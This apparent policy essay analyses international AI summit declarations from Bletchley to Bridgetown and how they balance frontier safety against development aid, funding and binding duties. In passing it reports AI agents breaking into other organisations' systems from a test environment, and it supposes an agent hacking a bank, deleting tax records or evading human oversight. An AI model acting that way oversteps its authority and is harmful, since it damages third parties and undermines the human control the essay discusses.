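In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, set limits on acceptable risk, and not develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep within those limits. In New Delhi, companies promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages. The New Delhi promises better address Liz Orembo's complaint about untested languages, but they wouldn't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

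The Paris Call of November 2026 is closer to Seoul. Its text, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to disclose known risks, support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and have ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training. No regulator can fine a company for breaking these promises, and the signatories did not agree on shared risk limits. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call was too weak.

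The American government also relies on agreements with companies. Brookings reports that CAISI, its testing centre, announced agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, having reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Trump's June order on early government access to new models was voluntary and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Washington thus prefers to avoid binding rules at home, even on safety.

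The testing agreements cover Google, which did not sign the Paris Call. But they are between the companies and the American government, so Kenya has no say in what happens if a test reveals a serious fault.

### Developing countries had their own reasons

India chose the theme of "impact" for a summit it organised, and many governments liked the choice. Powerful states did not impose the development theme, though the first step of the critics' argument can make it sound as if they did. According to Brookings, the focus shifted from safety to diffusion because much of the world wants to benefit from AI and fears being excluded by costs, regulations or unsuitable systems.

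The consultations before the UN's Geneva dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, produced similar evidence. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, and most other groups put safety first. The ranking doesn't separate rich governments from poor ones, but developing countries make up most of the UN's membership, and they are unlikely to have all adopted Washington's priorities.

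Governments can neglect their own citizens, a point the Internet Freedom Foundation would readily make about India's government. Another Brookings article, *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*, recounts a complaint that New Delhi's theme of "democratization" left little room for questions about the distribution of power and meaningful accountability. This is a fair criticism of the hosts, but it doesn't show that a foreign power chose the theme, or that people in developing countries would rather have talked about loss of control.

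Some developing countries also signed the safety texts. Kenya and South Africa joined the Finnish-Norwegian call, and Sierra Leone, one of the world's poorest countries, signed the Paris Call. They evidently didn't think their interest in development required leaving frontier developers unconstrained.

Safety language can serve powerful states just as well. The American order against Anthropic's models cited a security risk and cut off hospitals in allied countries. Vance's suspicion of large companies also has some basis, because a rule that requires expensive tests is easier for Microsoft to obey than for a new competitor. However, lawmakers can limit such a rule to the most capable models, which small firms don't build. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere signed the Paris Call while Google and Meta did not, which doesn't fit his theory well either. But the Call is voluntary,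 so a company that signed it might still oppose a law with the same content.

### Framing or the lack of binding duties

The Bletchley summit set no binding restraints that later summits could dilute. CEPA, a foreign policy research group in Washington, describes the summits from Bletchley to New Delhi as a gradual move away from restraint and towards growth. The AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* likewise describes an original safety vision that became more and more diluted. These are reasonable accounts of the summits' themes, but they make the constraints at the early summits look stronger than they were.

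Powerful states' refusal to accept international duties, whatever a summit's theme, better explains the lack of constraint. If New Delhi had been a safety summit, the Trump administration would most likely have refused to sign, as it did with the Paris Call nine months later, and frontier developers would have been as free as they are now. The European Union endorsed both the Paris statement of 2025 and the New Delhi Declaration, yet its AI Act still legally obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The United States signed at Bletchley but has no such binding law.

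Framing still affects what companies volunteer, and voluntary promises can become law. California now requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, much as companies had promised to do in Seoul. The resemblance doesn't prove that Seoul led to the law, but a legislator can more easily require something that companies say they already do. New Delhi produced no comparable model for controlling catastrophic risk. A state that has signed a friendly declaration on shared benefits may also find it less embarrassing to reject a stricter one. The successive drafts of the New Delhi text would be better evidence than the published declarations, because they could show whether negotiators removed a duty so that the United States would sign.

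Development language would matter much more if governments began to negotiate a binding treaty. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emissions targets for rich countries but not for developing ones. China counted as a developing country, so it had no target even after its emissions overtook those of the United States in about 2006. The United States never ratified the protocol, partly because China and India had no targets, so the exemption also gave it an excuse to avoid limits.

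The Montreal Protocol of 1987 on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer worked better. Developing countries, China included, got ten extra years to comply but then had to phase out the chemicals like everybody else. Richer members later created a fund to help developing countries pay. Industry's ability to develop substitutes helped, and frontier AI has no obvious equivalent. But the protocol shows that a treaty can make generous allowances for development and still impose binding duties.

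The simplest way to avoid Kyoto's mistake with AI would be to base duties on a model's capability. The UN's scientific panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to Brookings. A rule for companies that train models above a set capability would apply in both countries, whether or not China still called itself a developing country. Malawi wouldn't need an exemption, because no company there trains such a model.

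## How declarations try to join the two aims

None of the declarations since 2023 puts a legal duty on a frontier developer, but nearly all of them have passages on both safety and development. Diplomats have joined the two aims in four ways:

- Listing: signatories name both aims side by side, as leaders did in Seoul.
- A limiting clause: they pursue one aim on condition that it doesn't harm the other, as in the Finnish-Norwegian appeal.
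- Redefinition: they treat one aim as part of the other, as Mia Mottley does when she calls safety and inclusion inseparable.
- Exchange: one side provides money, computing power or help with testing, and the other cooperates on risk.

A single text can use several of these. The value of each depends on who has to act, by when, with what funding, and whether anyone checks that they do.

### Both aims in one list

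The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is mostly about frontier risk. Digital Watch's *The Bletchley declaration on AI safety* reproduces the text, in which signatories affirmed that AI should be safe "for the good of all" and said frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. They also noted the importance of bridging the digital divide and welcomed policies that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building". They did not commit to adopting those policies, so a rich government could spend nothing on them without breaking the declaration.

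In Seoul six months later, leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals", which doesn't help a minister who has to choose between them. The ministers' separate statement was more specific about risk. According to The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024), more than two dozen countries agreed to work together against "severe risks", such as a model that helps people make chemical or biological weapons or that evades human oversight. They also agreed to develop proposals before the Paris summit on the thresholds at which such risks become severe, but set no comparable task in the passages on inclusion.

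The Paris statement of February 2025 changed the order of the two aims. The first of its six priorities is making AI accessible to reduce digital divides, and "safe" is one of seven adjectives in the second. The signatories also praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary promises companies had made there. They kept safety among the priorities but took on no new obligations for it.

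Development did better at the Paris summit because it received some funding. Current AI, a foundation that supports AI in the public interest, launched there with an initial $400 million from governments, charities and companies. Global Issues' *At AI Summit, diplomats and Pharrell mull destiny of tech revolution* (2025) reports that Guterres urged the summit to use AI to narrow the gap between developed and developing countries, "not widen it". But countries did not have to accept any duty on frontier risk to benefit from the foundation's work.

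### New Delhi's seven pillars

The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 has the longest list, with seven pillars (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Under each pillar, the endorsing governments mention at least one voluntary product of the summit.

| Pillar | Product | What the endorsers do |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "Take note" |
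| Economic growth and social good | A collection of successful AI uses for others to copy | "Take note" |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a shared store of tools, tests and good practice | "Recognize" its development |
| Science | A network of scientific institutions | "Take note" |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for sharing knowledge | "Take note" of its development |
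| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a guide to workforce development | "Take note" |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI and a guide to infrastructure | "Recognize" the first, "take note" of the second |

Diplomats "take note" of something to record that it exists without approving or rejecting it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The closest governments come to a joint promise is that they "will work to foster shared understanding" while respecting national sovereignty. The pillar on access to AI resources, which matters most to the development agenda, is no more binding than the pillar on security.

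Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported that 86 countries backed the declaration when it came out, and that critics thought the text was too generic to protect the public. The ministry's list has since grown to 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Nigeria, Pakistan, South Africa and Barbados are not on the list, although all four have pressed at the UN for access or capacity.

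One draft of the declaration is public, so we can partly check the suspicion that negotiators removed safety duties to win American support. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a version dated 10 February, eleven days before publication. The final text only corrects spelling and grammar, such as changing "work to fostering" to "work to foster", and adds the endorsers' names. Negotiators removed no duties in those eleven days, because the draft had none. But the Council's copy is marked "revised", so there was at least one earlier version, and any bargaining over substance would have happened before 10 February.

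The companies made their promises on usage statistics and under-represented languages in a separate text, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The statistics are meant to help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills.

Both promises could help a developing country, depending on details that the companies control. Usage statistics are much more useful to a labour ministry in Dhaka if they separate Bangladesh from the rest of South Asia. A company could report progress after testing a model on ten simple questions in Amharic, but a hospital in Addis Ababa needs to know how well the model handles questions about drug doses. The promise on statistics was not new for Anthropic, which had already been publishing data on the use of its models for a year.

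### A limit on what safety may cost

Finland, Norway and their co-signatories wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", according to the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland. This condition is more useful than a list of aims because it rules out some kinds of oversight. A government could cite it against a safety rule that shuts out poorer countries.

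Whether a rule breaks the condition depends on how one measures the gap. Suppose people in a rich country get 100 units of benefit from AI, people in a poor country get 20, and a safety rule reduces each country's benefit by 10. The difference is still 80, so by that measure the gap has not widened. But the ratio has risen from 5:1 to 9:1, because the rich country has lost a tenth of its benefit and the poor country has lost half. The signatories did not choose a measure, so a diplomat could cite the same sentence to defend the rule or to attack it.

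The clause also covers only access to AI's benefits. India wants to build its own models, but a rule that stopped it from doing so might fully satisfy the clause if it guaranteed India cheap access to American ones. The clause also calls for governments to avoid worsening inequality, which is much less demanding than reducing it.

The signatories go further in one of their three requests, asking governments and regional organisations to ensure that countries everywhere have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". That would be real capacity building, but they name no sum, date or provider. They also ask companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing", but a company can drop a rule it has made for itself. Only governments can make testing mandatory for a developer that refuses, and the signatories don't ask them for a law requiring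 it.

### Safety with a wider meaning

The title of the American-drafted UN resolution of March 2024 calls for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development. Safety in this sense is a quality AI needs to be useful for development, so the two can hardly conflict. The General Assembly called on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" systems that cannot comply with human rights law. This language is unusually strong, but each state judges its own systems, and the resolution doesn't cover military AI. The Assembly also asked states to help developing countries gain access to AI, but did not specify how much help.

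Others have widened the meaning of safety much more openly. The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, want safety to include AI's "social, political, and economic impact". Guterres came close to this in September 2026, when he named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as three existential threats, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

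A wide definition of "AI safety" has a clear political advantage because it gives countries with no frontier laboratory something to gain from a safety summit. Mottley is also right that protecting people takes local expertise. But under this definition, a government could report progress on safety by training 500 teachers to use chatbots, without reducing the chance of a catastrophe. A declaration that uses the wide definition needs separate promises for each danger, or signatories will choose the danger that is easiest to address.

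### Help in return for cooperation

The General Assembly adopted the China-drafted resolution in July 2024, just over three months after the American resolution. It concentrates on capacity building and calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, a phrase that China can use against American export controls. The two resolutions could have formed a bargain in which one group of states accepts safety standards and another supplies technology. But neither depends on the other, and neither is binding, even on the governments that supported it.

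The Global Digital Compact of September 2024 covered both subjects. UN members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it, and asked for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity. This too fell short of an exchange, because the panel and the dialogue did not depend on the money and went ahead without it.

In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer agreed that developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations "will depend upon" financial cooperation and the transfer of technology. Donors who failed to pay could therefore expect less compliance. The AI resolutions and the Compact contain no such condition, so the help they promise depends on each donor's next budget.

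### Who must act, by when and with what money

The table compares the texts on the same questions. "None" in the money column means that the text specifies no amount, even if it encourages funding in general terms.

| Text | Who should act | Deadline | Money | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Frontier developers and governments | Another summit in 2024 | None | None |
| American-drafted resolution, 2024 | UN members | None of its own | None | None |
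| Seoul, 2024 | Governments | Proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit | None | None |
| Chinese-drafted resolution, 2024 | UN members | None of its own | None | None |
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | UN members and the Secretary-General | Financing options within a year | None | Review by UN members, from September 2027 |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Governments | None | $400 million for a separate foundation | None |
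| New Delhi, 2026 | Governments | None | None | None |
| Finnish-Norwegian appeal, 2026 | Companies, governments and UN members | None | None | Independent evaluators and perhaps a new institution |
| Bridgetown Call, 2026 | UN members, companies, financial institutions and foundations | About November 2027 for a risk framework | No reported sum | Independent oversight that nobody has yet designed |

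Outside checks appear mainly in texts from autumn 2026, after that summer's AI break-ins. Funding has not shown the same pattern.

### What governments and companies delivered

Governments have mostly kept their promises to create new bodies. At Seoul they agreed to build a network of publicly backed safety institutes, as SecurityWeek's *AI Companies Make Fresh Safety Promise at Seoul Summit* reported. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and later ran the tests in ten languages.

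The UN also set up the two bodies in the Compact. Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026) records his speech at the New Delhi summit, where he described the Scientific Panel and the planned Global Dialogue and argued that a few wealthy countries or billionaires can't be left to decide AI's future. The Panel held its first meeting online just after he returned from the summit, as he mentions in *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. The Panel presented its preliminary report in July 2026 at the opening of the Dialogue, nearly two years after the Compact.

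Two harder promises have gone badly. The Paris statement contained no thresholds for severe risk, although ministers in Seoul had meant to have proposals ready by then. On financing, Guterres delivered the options that UN members had asked for, but the proposed Global Fund still has no publicly known pledges. The thresholds were part of the safety agenda and the fund was part of the development agenda, so it is hard to argue that one agenda succeeded at the other's expense. Governments were much more willing to set up bodies that meet and publish reports than to pay large sums or agree on a limit.

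Companies have a mixed record. The number that signed the Seoul promises grew from 16 to 20, but METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frontier safety policies by the end of 2025. Publishing a policy is also easier than following it, and an outsider would struggle to know whether a company had reached the point at which it had promised to stop.

### What came out of Geneva

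The Global Dialogue of July 2026 tested whether a UN meeting could do more than list priorities. Guterres opened it with four: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). GDN Online reported that the organisers did not intend the meeting to produce a treaty.

A government and an outside expert or organisation co-chaired each thematic discussion. Participants could suggest priority actions for the co-chairs to consider in their summary, according to the United Nations transcript. No government has to approve a co-chairs' summary, so it can record an idea that a powerful government dislikes, but for the same reason no government has to carry the idea out. If Kenya proposes shared testing centres and the summary mentions them, Kenya can quote the summary in the next negotiation, but nobody has promised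 to pay for the centres.

Some participants thought the Dialogue had produced enough to act on. Two months later, Rebecca Finlay, who helped lead its discussion of safe and secure AI, wrote in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* that "the roadmap" was "already in our hands" (Finlay, 2026). She may be right that governments know what to do about the risks, but the record since Bletchley suggests that they more often lack a reason to act than a plan.

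### Critics from both directions

Advocates of stronger controls think the summits gave up too much safety for development and growth. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, describes a turn to "boosterism" that left the risks unresolved. A petition addressed to the New Delhi summit, *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again*, quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who felt that the Paris organisers were almost "trying to undo Bletchley". His complaint that the Paris declaration omitted safety goes a little too far, because the declaration has a passage on the earlier summits, but he was right that it added nothing to them.

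Some groups want to pause all frontier development. In *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, the campaign group PauseAI asked supporters to sign a petition and email their governments before the New Delhi summit. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and strong public support for building it. That condition was much stricter than anything governments had signed by then.

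Advocates of a moratorium would make a better case to developing countries if they also proposed cheap access to existing models. Guterres supports slowing down when risks become too great, but according to Xinhua, he warned in September that "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" pauses will not solve the problem. If only American companies paused, for example, users would move to Chinese models.

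Other critics, such as Liz Orembo, think the safety agenda still defines harm too narrowly. The Elders' wider definition answers part of her complaint but would strengthen PauseAI's, since a declaration on surveillance, elections and data centres can be very good and still leave a developer free to train a superintelligence. A longer list of shared principles would not satisfy either group, but both could support a text with separate duties on developers and on the governments that deploy their products.

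### Bridgetown, 23 November 2026

Nationnews' *Barbados to host international AI safety summit* (2026) reported on 31 October that Barbados would host the summit with the UN just over three weeks later. The summit aimed to close the gap between fast-growing risks and many countries' capacity to respond, Global Issues reported. More than 250 delegates came from governments, technology companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society, according to 谭.

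The result was the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. It was not a negotiated outcome, so its wording doesn't show what governments could all accept, and nobody can hold the United States, China or even Barbados to it as a promise. But no government could demand weaker language in return for signing, which may be why the Call is more specific than the New Delhi Declaration about what should happen next.

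Telecompaper reports that Finland's minister Lulu Ranne thought the summit had heeded the Finnish-Norwegian appeal, and it did in part. Human control was central to the appeal, and Mottley told reporters that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. But the framework that Guterres outlined does not include the appeal's most demanding ideas, which were compulsory tests before release and an institution that convenes states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

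### The proposed risk management framework

Guterres asked UN members for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. allAfrica lists its six elements:

1. shared safety measures
2. common approaches to testing
3. clear safeguards and standards
4. basic transparency requirements
5. independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
6. support so that every country can put the rest into practice

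The framework thus includes support for poorer countries, whereas the Bletchley signatories had only welcomed helpful policies. But nobody has proposed making support and duties conditional on each other, either by delaying a country's duties until the support arrives or by withdrawing support from a government that refuses to report incidents.

The support would help with some elements more than others. Evaluating an advanced model independently requires access to the developer, and even an office in Lilongwe with excellent staff won't get that unless the developer or its government allows it. The support would help more with common approaches to testing. Guterres wants every country to be able to check that AI systems work safely in its own setting, and staff with a shared method and some computing power could start on that quickly. According to 谭, he also told the summit that no single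 model for managing AI risk suits every country. A sensible framework would therefore have common rules for frontier developers and leave much more room for national choice in areas such as welfare or health care.

Incident reporting may be the easiest place to begin. Xinhua reports that Guterres wants more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries can learn from one another. If a developer discovered that its agents had entered a foreign company's systems, it could tell the victim's government, which could warn other firms that use the same software. Reporting costs very little compared with a data centre, and it helps countries that will never test a frontier model. But someone in the receiving government has to read the report and know what to do, which many low-income countries can't yet rely on.

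The deadline for the framework is less clear than most of the coverage suggests. Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, quotes Guterres calling for member states to "coordinate efforts" and develop the framework "within the next year". But in the remarks that allAfrica quotes, the call from Bridgetown is for UN members to "begin discussions". A single meeting in 2027 would fulfil the second request but do almost nothing toward the first.

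Even the looser request depends on people who were not in charge in Bridgetown. Guterres, who is about to leave office, said he would advise his successor, whom UN members had not yet chosen, that humanity must control AI to keep control of its world. The UN took nearly two years to go from agreeing on a scientific panel and a dialogue to holding the first session of the Dialogue. A framework with standards and independent oversight is much harder to negotiate, so it seems unlikely to be finished by November 2027.

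Governments could take up this work when the Dialogue meets again in New York in 2027, or when UN members review the Global Digital Compact in the session that starts that September. Grenada Chronicle describes international regulation as distant while the United States and China compete, but mentions a more modest start suggested by Guterres, in which countries agree on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight. A group of willing states could begin this without the United States or China, but they would have no power to inspect most frontier laboratories.

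Guterres's public summary joined the two aims more boldly than his framework does. AI models, he said, "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety", and AI must reduce inequality. Taken literally, the first half would stop developers from training a stronger model until they could control it. None of the framework's six elements includes a pause or a rule for deciding when one is needed.

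### Investment and shared processors

The Call appeals for more investment in the Global South and names who should pay, but it sets no amount, so a foundation could comply with even a tiny increase in spending. Donors can also decide what counts as AI capacity.

The participants' proposal for shared regional pools of processors is more concrete. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would set them up together. Xinhua's account doesn't give their size, cost or location.

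Suppose 15 Caribbean states shared 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At about $30,000 each, the chips would cost $30 million, not counting servers, buildings or staff. Running and cooling them all year might take 12 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, or about $3 million at 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. The pool would supply 8.76 million chip-hours a year, or 584,000 for each state.

That is plenty for local work but far too little for a frontier laboratory. Adapting an existing open-weight model to a Caribbean creole might occupy eight chips for a week, or 1,344 chip-hours, so each state could run more than 400 such projects a year. Meta used about 31 million chip-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024. Repeating that would occupy the whole pool for three and a half years.

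Regional pools of shared chips conflict little with frontier safety, because they would help a country build, adapt and test models without adding another competitor at the frontier. A user could still strip the safeguards from an open-weight model on these chips, so the operator should record who uses them and for what, as universities already do for their supercomputers.

Idle chips are a bigger worry. Over five years, the chips and electricity in this example would cost $45 million, or about $1 per chip-hour if every chip were always busy. If the chips sat idle two thirds of the time, each useful hour would cost two to three times as much, and renting might be cheaper. Fifteen small states may not have enough trained people to keep 1,000 chips busy, at least at first. Donors who pay for a pool should also pay for people to use it, and could rent machines until demand is clear.

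A pool could also become the first real exchange between the two agendas. Members might get computing time in return for reporting AI incidents and sharing test results in their own languages. Donors would commit to covering running costs for several years and accept outside evaluation of their companies' models. Without that evaluation, poor countries would have to take on duties to get help, while the countries that create most of the frontier risk would take on none.

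### Safety as a condition of sale

In Bridgetown, Mottley and French president Emmanuel Macron suggested another kind of exchange, in which customers demand safety in return for their business. An interviewer asked Mottley whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier company's models in an emergency, and whether the company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She agreed with both, and said of the switch, "It has to be a condition of the sale". In a video message, Macron reported that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to get access to markets.

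A kill switch would work if the danger came from a model that Barbados had bought, such as an agent that began deleting tax records. It would do nothing against an agent that attacked the bank from a laboratory's test environment in California, as the agents in the summer's incidents did to other organisations. The duty to pay is more useful in that case because it gives the company a reason to prevent the attack. But a Barbadian court could not easily collect from a company with no property in Barbados, so the duty would need support in American law or an international agreement.

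Not everyone in Bridgetown saw a conflict between caution and AI sales. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety", but that its spread in the Global South needed to speed up. Microsoft profits from that spread. Still, the two statements are compatible if he meant caution about new frontier models and faster spread of well-tested existing ones.

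A company can refuse a small country's conditions and leave. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year in Barbados and would have to spend $15 million a year to meet Barbadian safety conditions. It would do better to withdraw, and Barbados would lose access to the models without making anybody safer. If 30 similar countries set identical conditions, the company would still spend about $15 million, but leaving would lose it $300 million in revenue. If each country set different conditions, the cost could rise to $450 million and the company might leave them all. Small states therefore have a practical reason to want the common standards in Guterres's framework, even if the money for capacity never arrives.
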